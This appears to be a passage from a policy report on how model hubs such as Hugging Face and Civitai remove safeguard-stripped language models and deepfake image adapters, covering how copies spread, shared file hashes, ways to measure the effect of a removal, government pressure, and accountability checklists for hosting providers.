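The people who strip models and the people who repackage them are mostly different. At least 1,055 accounts published originals (the producers) and at least 1,011 published copies, but only 24% of the producers also published copies. Most producers (61%) released a single model. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 4,205 copies, or 52% of the total.

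These counts are uncertain because a language model sorted the repositories and nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand. If one in ten of the repositories it accepted did not belong, the totals would be about 10% too high. The ratio of copies to originals would change little unless errors were much more common in one group than in the other. The study also counts repositories, not distinct sets of weights, and leaves out copies on other hubs.

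### Image models on eight hubs

Wang and colleagues collected their 23,947 image models from eight hubs, using 99 keywords taken mainly from the hubs' own rules. The models date from October 2022 to May 2026. To find copies, the researchers looked for pages that named another hub as the source or said the model was a mirror. They found 9,760 such models, or 40.76% of the collection.

The 40.76% figure measures how much of the collection consists of copies, not how likely people are to copy a particular model. The study counts every version and every copy separately, and 8,318 of the 9,760 copies are listings on one archive site, where every entry is a copy by design. Without the archive, 1,442 of the remaining 15,629 models are labelled copies, about 9%. The figure also leaves out copies uploaded without any mention of their source.

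The study's other prominent figure has a similar problem. Its abstract reports that 11.99% of the models remained accessible after bans on their original platforms. That is 997 models, all originally from Civitai, out of the archive's 8,318 listings. The same 997 make up 4.2% of the whole collection. Neither percentage measures how many of the models a hub removes will survive elsewhere. Measuring that would require starting with all the models Civitai removed and then looking for copies. Some of the 997 may also have disappeared from Civitai because their uploaders deleted them.

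Wang and colleagues counted a use as harmful if any of seven hubs restricted it, even if the hub hosting the model did not, so some models in the study are not harmful in the ordinary sense. For example, an adapter that draws an invented adult in a sexualised pose counts, although Civitai allows it. About 76% of the models were for sexual content and 38% raised intellectual property concerns, with many in both groups. Only 935 models, about 4%, were for depicting real people. The results are therefore better evidence of how lawful adult models and fan art spread than of how undressing tools do. Unlike 10a Labs, Wang and colleagues checked their classifier against human experts.

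The archive mostly lists links to files on other companies' servers. Of its listings, 2,099 included links to Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded 3,820 files. The archive publishes no content policy, but it depends partly on Hugging Face, which has one.

### Copying after Civitai's rule changes

On 23 April 2025 Civitai tightened its content rules under pressure from payment companies. Wang and colleagues found more new models that month than in any other. About 62% of the new models were on the archive, and 79% of the archive's share had arrived from Civitai on 24 April. Since Civitai gained 451 of the month's models, these percentages imply at least 570 archive listings on that day.

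This looks more like copying than migration, the researchers' term for it. Civitai gained almost as many new models in May (446) as in April (451), so their makers had not left. A few archivists importing models in bulk could have caused the burst, but its timing makes it very likely that the new rules prompted it.

A month later Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* called the site a critical resource for making non-consensual content. This fits Hawkins and colleagues' finding, shortly before the ban, that Civitai hosted the overwhelming majority of the deepfake models they identified.

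By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. Hundreds of people had joined the effort to save them. The new pages had such generic names that searching for a celebrity's name would not have found them. The reporter located them using a list of deleted models and their file hashes from two University of Zurich researchers.

After Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models its reporters had reviewed, the company removed some of them by 24 July but left others up, including a video model of an actress that referred to a film she made at 15. The most prolific uploaders kept their accounts, and a brief further search found many more deepfake models on the site. Nearly a year later, in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the hub also had tools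 for making fake nudes of members of Congress and a senior judge. Those tools may have been unrelated to the Civitai models, but they show that the hub still had the same problem.

Civitai's ban still had some effect. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the 5,000 on Hugging Face were about a tenth of them. Others were probably on private computers or on hosts the reporter did not search, and the archivists may have saved the most popular ones first. But someone who wanted a model of a little-known woman could no longer count on finding it in one well-organised catalogue.

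Nobody is known to have repeated the count by Hawkins and colleagues since the ban. Their total of almost 35,000 deepfake models can't be compared with the 935 that Wang and colleagues found a year later, because the two searches were too different. Models of real people often carry only the person's name, so a search for words such as "nudify" would miss them.

### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply of safeguard-stripped models. Targeting three accounts sounds easier than targeting a thousand. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that Hugging Face removed every stripped model from the targeted accounts.

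| | All producers | Three largest redistributors |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts to act against | At least 1,055 | 3 |
| What would disappear | 3,471 originals | 4,205 copies |
| What would remain | Copies in other people's accounts | 3,471 originals and 3,959 copies |
| Who could replace the losses | Anyone who had saved an original | Any other redistributor, using the originals |

A middle course would be to focus on the 22 producers that made 31% of the originals, or about 1,080. But removing those originals would still leave most of their copies online.

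Removing the three redistributors' copies would affect obscure models most. Suppose each copy has a 51.5% chance of being in one of the three accounts, independently of the others. If an original has k copies, the chance that the three accounts hold all of them is

0.515^k

The chance of losing every copy is 52% for a model with one copy, 27% for a model with two and about 0.3% for a model with nine. These figures rest on the crude assumption that copies are lost independently, but popular models would almost certainly keep some copies. Other accounts could also replace the lost ones, because repackaging a model takes much less skill than altering it. The largest redistributor runs a partly automated service that converts models on request. Its users have started about 3,000 discussions there, and they could ask someone else if it closed.

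One of the three accounts is no longer on Hugging Face, and its 936 copies are gone from the site too. 10a Labs does not say who removed the account. It writes that the copies persist elsewhere but does not say how many, so the best available test of its argument still has no result. Hugging Face could supply one from its download records.

Closing the accounts would also remove a lot of harmless work. One of the three had published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were in the study. Even those 364 might be acceptable under the rule proposed earlier.

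A hub would do better to start by asking the redistributors for help. It could send them a list of the models it has removed, ask them not to convert those, and require them to keep any warning label on their copies. That means persuading very few people, since one of the three describes itself as part of the team behind another. If a redistributor kept republishing models that the hub had removed for good reason, the hub could more easily justify suspending it.

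When the hub finds a derivative that breaks its rule, it should remove the original and every copy it can identify on the same day. Removing only the original leaves the copies available, and a redistributor can quickly make new copies if the original stays up.

### When friction is enough

10a Labs also has evidence that a hub can reduce use without removing every copy. It identified 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to a language model stripped of its safeguards. About 30 of these projects appeared each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

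Producers released about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a new tool made producing them much easier, and about 338 a month after that. Growth in projects had already sped up in the middle of the year, so the jump in supply could not have started it. 10a Labs attributes the faster growth in projects to a local-model registry that had become easier to use. About 43% of the projects' instructions mentioned the registry, compared with 14% that mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. A single family of models, which users could install from the registry with one command, accounted for 30% of the projects.

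This evidence is about timing and doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Developers were building more AI software of every kind in 2025, and some of the instructions may mention the registry only because it supplies a program for running models. Still, the explanation is plausible, because someone making a chatbot over a weekend will probably take the first suitable model that installs properly without looking at the thousands of others.

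If so, a registry could reduce casual use by dropping one well-known entry, even if dozens of copies stayed on Hugging Face. People with a strong motive would put up with the inconvenience, much as Kiwi Farms' core members followed it through its outages. 10a Labs' classifier labeled 25% of the projects explicitly malicious. Their makers are probably harder to discourage than the rest, although some may be curious beginners who would also give up.

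Models are easiest to access through hosted-inference services, where users don't have to install anything. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the image models they studied on two commercial services of this kind, almost all on one. These included 151 advertised for depicting real people and 136 advertised for sexual content involving minors. More than a third of the 3,930 had come from the archive's listings. The services do not publish how often customers use each model, so the harm is unknown. Wang and colleagues recommend that such companies screen models before offering them.

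Friction makes the most sense for models with both legitimate and harmful uses. It is a poor substitute for removal when one determined person can do severe damage, or when a model is made to generate fake nude images of a particular woman. Deterring a hundred casual users helps her little if her former partner still gets the model.

### Sharing fingerprints between hubs

Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share the hashes, or file fingerprints, of models that break their rules and tell one another about removals. If Civitai had given Hugging Face the hashes of the models it was about to delete, Hugging Face could have recognised exact copies as they arrived, even under new names. Checking a hash takes a fraction of a second, so even a hub run by volunteers could do it.

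Hugging Face would still have had to decide what to do with a match. 404 Media points out that Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content without explicit consent but does not expressly forbid models of real people. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and somebody might want those for satire.

Converting a file changes its hash, so none of the 8,164 repackaged copies in the 10a Labs study would match its original. A hub could list the hash of each known copy, but it would have to compare weights to catch new conversions.

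A shared list of hashes should be most useful against image adapters that depict real people, and least useful against large language models stripped of their safeguards. Adapters made up 95% of the models Wang and colleagues collected, and they are already small, so people have little reason to compress them.

A shared list of removed models' hashes would also spread mistakes. Sorrel, the invented security model, was off its hub for nine days before a second reviewer restored the files on appeal. If the hub had shared Sorrel's hash on the day of removal, other hubs might have deleted the model too, and its makers would have had to appeal to each of them. Every entry should therefore give the rule applied and the reason for the removal. A hub that reverses a decision should correct the entry the same day. Other hubs should normally review a match quickly before acting, but they should block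 a tool for making child sexual abuse images at once.

The list should cover only harms that all its members restrict. Otherwise, the strictest hub would in effect set the rules for everyone. For example, Hugging Face removed the singing model of Xi Jinping, and without this limit a government could get such a model onto every hub's list by persuading one company. Sexual deepfakes of real people are a good place to start, since all seven hubs in the policy comparison restrict them.

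Lawyers might advise some hubs not to join. A hub that received an entry with a clear explanation, and found the same file on its own servers, could hardly claim later that it had not known. It would have to act or risk losing its protection under the EU's Digital Services Act. That would help the woman whose face the adapter reproduces, because one successful complaint could oblige several companies to act.

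Hubs should keep the entries private and publish only totals, because a public list of removed models would help people find surviving copies. The archive is unlikely to join, but that matters less if the companies that store the files take part. Hugging Face stores 3,820 of the files the archive lists, and could check them against Civitai's removals without the archive's help.

To avoid the copying that followed Civitai's advance notice, a hub planning a similar ban could stop public downloads on the day it announces the rule, while still letting uploaders retrieve their own files and appeal. If it also sent the fingerprints to other hubs that morning, they could start checking new uploads before the copying began. Some uploaders would still have saved their models in advance, as many Civitai users did after the April changes.

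### What to measure before and after a removal

In questions for the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked how many harmful tools Hugging Face had identified and acted against. The answers would show how much the company had done. To learn whether removing a tool reduced its use, a hub needs records from before the removal, which it can't recreate afterwards.

It should start with downloads of the model, its known copies and its closest substitutes, all added together. Suppose people download Larch's derivative 1,000 times in the week before the hub removes it. They download copies of it 400 times and similar undressing models 600 times, for a total of 2,000. A month later the derivative's page is gone, but weekly downloads of the copies have risen to 700 and those of the similar models to 900. The total is now 1,600. If downloads of unrelated image adapters grew by 10% over the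 same month, the hub would have expected 2,200 without the removal. The estimated effect is

1 − 1,600 / 2,200 ≈ 27%

A hub would report a fall of 100% if it looked only at the page it had removed, and 20% if it compared only the two totals. The estimate of 27% depends on how well the unrelated adapters represent what would have happened without the removal, so the hub should choose those adapters before it sees the results.

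Downloads don't capture everything, so the table lists other measures that a hub could use alongside them.

| Measure | Before removal | After removal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving copies | Share of the models that already have a copy elsewhere | Share of all the removed models with a working copy after a day, a week, a month and three months | Misses private copies and those the hub can't recognise |
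| Repeat uploads | How often the same accounts upload similar models | New uploads by those accounts or accounts linked to them | People can return under other names |
| Apps and hosted services | Those known to use the model | Those still running, and which model they use now | Many do not disclose their model |
| Victims' complaints | Number per month, by model where known | The same count for at least three months | Publicity can raise the number even if abuse falls |
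| Mistakes | Reviewers' error rate on a test sample | Share of removals reversed on appeal | Some people with a good case never appeal |

The most obvious gap in the research so far is the share of removed models that survive as copies on other hosts. The hub should calculate this share from every model it removed, including those that never reappeared. By that measure, about 10% of the real-person models removed from Civitai were known to survive on Hugging Face in July 2025. The rate across all hosts must be at least as high, but nobody has published it.

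The hub should also check how quickly copies return, because a single total for the month doesn't show this. Suppose 40% of removed models are back after a month. If most of them took three weeks to reappear, the hub has time to catch them with regular scans. If most returned within an hour, it needs to check files at upload.

A hub could test milder sanctions with an experiment. Hugging Face could sort safeguard-stripped models, such as the thousands that Stokel-Walker reported, into groups that users might treat as interchangeable, then gate a random half of the groups for two months. It should gate whole groups because users who met a gate on one model might download its nearest equivalent. If total downloads fell much more in the gated groups than in the others, and fewer GitHub projects used the gated models, the case for friction would have much better support than it has now. A hub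 should not try this with adapters that make sexual pictures of real people, because it would have to leave half of them up on purpose.

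## Holding the enforcer to account

A hub can use measurements like these to check whether its removals work, but outsiders also need to know why it removed a model. The hub may have applied its published rule, an official may have privately asked for the removal, the hub's owner may have wanted a rival gone, or staff may have copied another company's blocklist. The uploader can't tell which of these happened from the missing page alone.

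### When a government request becomes coercion

The US Supreme Court explained the difference between persuading a company and coercing it in *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous May 2024 decision. Maria Vullo regulated banks and insurers in New York. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she published letters urging them to reconsider their business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she also met privately with executives of Lloyd's, the insurance market, and told them she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

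The Court held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Vullo could criticise the NRA, ask insurers to drop it and punish real breaches of insurance law, but she could not use her power over insurers to make them punish the NRA for its views. Courts commonly consider the official's wording and tone, the official's authority over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

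Suppose a Commerce Department official phones a hub about a language model that mocks the president. If she says only that the model is in poor taste, she is trying to persuade. If she adds that her office is considering the parent company's export licences, the call looks much more like Vullo's alleged meeting. By contrast, an official who openly cites a criminal law against Larch's undressing derivative is enforcing a law rather than suppressing an opinion.

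*Vullo* is of limited use to an uploader whose model has been removed. It protects speech, and courts have not settled how far model weights count as speech. The uploader would also need to know that an official had called the platform. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, the Court dismissed a challenge to federal officials' contacts with social networks because the plaintiffs could not adequately link their injuries to the officials rather than to the platforms' own policies. An uploader who receives no reasons would have the same difficulty. The NRA knew a great deal about its case, but an appeals court still rejected its damages claim against Vullo in 2025 because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

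Some of the pressure over open models in 2026 has been at least this hard to see. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials stopped it. One of Axios' unnamed sources described a slower approach, using government purchasing rules, public pressure campaigns and threats to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that officials also floated warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators.

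A company can challenge a published order in court, but it has nothing to challenge if it drops a model because of an official's hint. Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. TikTok lost, but it knew what the law required and could answer the government's public arguments in court.

### When hubs copy one another's lists

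Private companies can also spread a decision without government involvement. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), by the legal scholar evelyn douek, uses "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms remove material together without adequate oversight. A leading example is the database of terrorist images and videos that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced in 2016. Members share hashes of material they have removed, but outsiders cannot inspect the database to check whether those removals were justified.

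douek does not want companies to stop cooperating altogether. Small platforms often cannot afford to find such material themselves, and people who lose one platform move to another. She is less worried about shared lists of child abuse images, which the law defines fairly clearly, than about lists of terrorist content, where people disagree about what belongs. In the second case, whoever controls the list can decide the matter for every platform that uses it.

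Copying also makes a single judgement look like several. Suppose five hubs each have a 5% chance of wrongly removing Sorrel, the invented security model. If they judge it independently, the chance that all five make the mistake is

0.05^5 ≈ 0.0000003

or about three in ten million. If four of them simply copy the first, the chance is 5%, and Sorrel's makers may then face five companies that each cite the others as confirmation. Real hubs would not be fully independent, since their staff read the same pages, but separate reviews would still catch some errors. Each hub should record which removals began with a shared list and who reviewed them locally. Because the entries themselves should stay private, an outside auditor needs permission to inspect them.

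### Nvidia's interests in Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia announced its purchase of Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. An owner might want the hub's enforcement to favour its own business. Huang promised that the hub would continue to support models "from every model builder" and that developers would not need Nvidia's chips. He did not mention search rankings or removals in his announcement, though favouritism would be hardest to notice there.

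Nvidia has several interests that could bias its enforcement. It sells more chips when more people run models, and Fortune (2026) reports that it sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue, so it has a reason to leave too much online. It is also the largest contributor of open models to Hugging Face, with more than 500, and could gain by ranking its own models above competitors' or by enforcing the rules more strictly against derivatives of competitors' models. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that Nvidia also works with closed-model companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies might welcome fewer open alternatives.

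Nvidia, the new owner, also depends on decisions by the US government. Export controls affect its business, and the Justice Department can challenge the purchase. An official who wanted a model removed would therefore have more ways to pressure Hugging Face than when it was independent. There is no public evidence that any official or anyone at Nvidia has interfered with a removal. However, Fortune reports that Hugging Face's founders turned down a $500 million investment in 2025 that would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder, because they wanted to stay independent.

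In late October the Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals and "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The inquiry is about competition, but its outcome could also affect safety. If regulators required Hugging Face to treat every developer's models alike, they would need to allow an exception for models that break a published rule and then monitor how the company used that exception.

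### Two complaints about sexual deepfakes

Senator Hassan's letter of 30 July is easy to classify because she asked Hugging Face about sexual images of women and children, regardless of where the models came from or which company gained. The letter is public. Besides the questions described earlier, she asked what review an image-editing Space went through before it became accessible, and how Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service divided responsibility for preventing misuse.

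Under the *Vullo* considerations, the letter is persuasion because Hassan mentioned no penalty and a senior member of the minority party normally cannot compel a company to answer. For the same reasons, the letter may achieve little. The deadline has passed, and no reply is publicly known. Hassan also asked how many tools the company had removed but not how many it had removed by mistake, so the company would have looked best by reporting a large number of removals.

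Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, had referred the AI Forensics findings to the European Commission, Pharos and Arcom. Pharos is the French police service that receives reports of illegal online material, and Arcom is the media regulator that supervises platforms in France under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

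This complaint is also about safety, and it went to bodies with legal powers. The Commission's strongest powers under the DSA cover only the largest platforms. National regulators supervise smaller ones, mainly in the country where the company has its EU base, so Arcom may matter more than the Commission. The Commission has confirmed that it is examining the findings, but neither French body is known to have announced a result. If one of them orders a removal, the DSA requires the order to give reasons and a legal basis, which creates a record that a private phone call from a minister's office would not.

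### The House report on Chinese models

The report that the Republican-led House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) published on 20 November is much harder to classify. The committees studied why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and examined Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. The parts of the committees' report that Bot Mutiny reviewed contained no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

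In their safety argument, the committees point out that the latest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the most capable open-weight model at hacking when the US standards institute assessed it. They also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. This second concern makes a model's origin relevant to safety, because a buyer who cannot fully inspect the model has to consider who trained it and which government can give the developer orders. The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Years after the first official warning about such equipment, Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

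But the committees also want American companies to win customers. They found that the United States has no open-weight model that matches Chinese ones on price and performance, and their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists other recommendations, including a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. The bill of materials would be useful whatever a model's origin, but the ban would block harmless Chinese models without restricting dangerous American ones.

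These motives can be separated by imagining the same model with a different developer. If a complaint about its hacking ability would disappear if the developer were in Texas, the complaint is probably about origin or competition. Just Security similarly argues for testing all capable models for the same dangers and allowing those that pass on the market. It calls raising safety concerns only against Chinese models a "smokescreen for protectionism". That goes too far if hidden flaws are a real possibility, but anyone who relies on that possibility should say what evidence would change their mind. Testing models for the same dangers is feasible. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3, the Chinese model that had alarmed Washington, was significantly weaker at hacking than other leading models.

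Pending bills would extend origin rules to derivatives. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that a section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models from Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese companies, as well as models substantially derived from them through fine-tuning, merging or compression. A military hospital could not use a derivative of Alibaba's Qwen to summarise discharge letters. The section would not cover Larch's undressing derivative unless Larch came from one of the listed companies. A government may reasonably be choosy about the models it uses. But a hub that learns to trace ancestry by comparing weights, as described earlier, will also be able to enforce a wider ban on Chinese models if officials ask for one.

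Cloud companies may be next to face such requests. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

The table compares these demands and adds the abandoned White House order.

| Demand | Main concern | What the public can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
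| Hassan's letter | Safety | The questions and deadline | Any reply, or removals that followed |
| French referral | Safety | Who made it and which bodies received it | Any evidence the French bodies gathered or conclusions they reached |
| House report | Safety, national origin and competition | About 50 pages of findings and recommendations | A classified annex, classified briefings and closed-door meetings with industry |
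| Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia | Competition | An account from unnamed sources | The full questions and the companies' answers |
| Abandoned order on hosting Chinese models | National origin, with security as the reason | An account from unnamed sources | The draft, and whether officials discussed it with hosts |

The House committees also consulted American developers of leading AI models, some of which compete with the Chinese ones. The developers' advice may have been sound, but outsiders cannot check what they asked for.

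### What each remedy would reveal

No single remedy would expose all these kinds of influence, and some cost far more than others.

| Remedy | What it would reveal | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal statistics | How often the provider acts, under which rules, and how often it reverses itself | The reason for a particular decision | Low, if staff record each decision |
| Public log of government requests | Who asked for what, under which law, and what the provider did | Conversations nobody writes down; requests under secrecy orders | Low, apart from legal review |
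| Researcher access | Patterns the provider did not look for or did not want to publish | Anything the provider did not record | Moderate, mainly staff time and privacy protection |
| Independent audit | Whether the records are accurate and staff follow the rules | Problems outside the auditor's instructions | High |
| Outside appeals body | Mistakes in the cases people bring | Removals nobody contests | A fee for each case |
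| Statute that names the duty | What the state requires, in words a court can interpret | Informal pressure beyond the statute | Years of political work, then compliance costs for every host it covers |

Removal statistics can mislead if a hub reports only a total. A figure of 10,000 removals could mean that the hub took down 10,000 undressing tools or that it deleted an archive of fan art. The hub should break the total down by rule, sanction and source of the complaint, and by the developer and country of the original model. Outsiders could then at least see whether derivatives of rivals' models were removed much more often than derivatives of Nvidia's own, and ask why.

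A log of government requests is the best way to expose the kind of pressure alleged in *Vullo*. GitHub already publishes government takedown requests. A model hub should also log requests that cite no law, including those made by phone, and record whether its own rules would have required the removal anyway. If a police investigation requires secrecy, the hub can delay publishing the entry but still count it in the totals. Staff may be reluctant to write down an awkward call, so the hub should tell officials that it acts only on written requests.

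Researchers can find patterns that a company has no reason to look for. The DSA lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, and a smaller hub could offer similar access voluntarily. It could remove names from its decision records to protect uploaders, and let researchers examine dangerous files only on its own machines.

An audit can test whether the published figures are true. Suppose an auditor re-examines 400 randomly chosen removals and finds that 40 were mistakes. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of about

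1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) ≈ 0.03

or three percentage points. At an assumed hour per case and $150 an hour, the work costs $60,000. The auditor should spend as much again on complaints that the hub rejected, because otherwise a hub that never removes anything would pass.

The same method can test for bias about national origin. The auditor could take 400 removed derivatives of Chinese models and 400 of American ones, hide the developers' names and ask experienced reviewers to judge them again. If the reviewers found that 20% of the Chinese group and 8% of the American group had been removed by mistake, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. The test would not be perfectly blind, since reviewers might recognise some models from the answers they give, but it would be much better evidence than a company's assurance that it treats everyone alike.

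An outside appeals body gives individual uploaders a remedy, but it can find a pattern in the enforcer's decisions only if enough people appeal, and someone whose hobby model has 30 downloads may not bother.

### Whether formal rules help users

The best argument for a statute is that both sides can cite it. If the law requires hosts to remove tools for undressing real people once they know about them, a victim can insist on removal, and a host can tell an official who wants a satirical model removed that the law does not cover such models. Uploaders can also ask a court to interpret the law. When an official applies informal pressure instead, the host may find it easiest to agree, because the official has power over it and the uploader usually does not.

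Critics reply that formal rules favour the companies best able to afford them. Suppose audits, reports and legal advice cost $300,000 a year. That is 15% of revenue for a hub that takes in $2 million, but 0.1% for one that takes in $300 million. If the smaller hub closes, more people depend on the larger one, and a government has fewer companies to pressure. Fines can also encourage hosts to remove lawful models, as Balkin warns.

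Each argument holds for some rules. Written reasons and log entries take little work, so even a small hub can provide them, but annual audits make sense only for large hubs. A legislature can reduce over-removal by penalising hosts for ignoring good complaints or having no working process, rather than for an honest mistake about a single file. It should also require hosts to publish their wrongful removals.

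A statute can still be unfair. If Congress barred hosts from carrying Chinese models, the duty would be clear, but many harmless derivatives would disappear. With a formal rule, people could see that the criterion was national origin and oppose it, but that would not make it a good criterion.

### A checklist for judging a provider's programme

An inspector, a regulator or a provider's own board can use the questions below, which apply most fully to a large hub. A small hub could reasonably lack an outside audit, and a company that rents out bare machines doesn't need to test models it cannot see. If the provider cannot support an answer with a document, the inspector should treat that answer as unproven, however confident the staff are.

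| Question | Document that would prove it |
|---|---|
| Does the rule name harms that a reviewer can recognise? | The published rule, with dated earlier versions |
| Do different reviewers reach similar decisions? | Results from cases that two reviewers judged separately |
| Does the provider know what it misses and wrongly flags? | A test report with error rates and an explanation of how staff chose the sample |
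| Does it use the mildest sanction that would interrupt the harm? | Decision records that explain why milder ones were not enough |
| Do uploaders learn what they did wrong? | A random sample of statements of reasons |
| Does someone new hear each appeal? | An appeals log with dates, outcomes and both reviewers' roles |
| Can a person in a fake image complain privately? | The private reporting form and a record of response times |
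| Can outsiders see what governments ask for? | The public log, which an auditor has compared with internal messages |
| Are decisions independent of the owner's sales and model teams? | A written policy, access records for removals and rankings, and a comparison with rivals' models |
| Does it check entries from shared blocklists? | The sharing agreement and records of local reviews and corrections |
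| Does it keep only the customer data it needs? | A deletion schedule and records of who opened customers' files |
| Do removals reduce use? | Measurements from before and after that include copies and substitutes |
| Has anyone independent checked these answers? | The full audit report, including who paid and who chose the cases |
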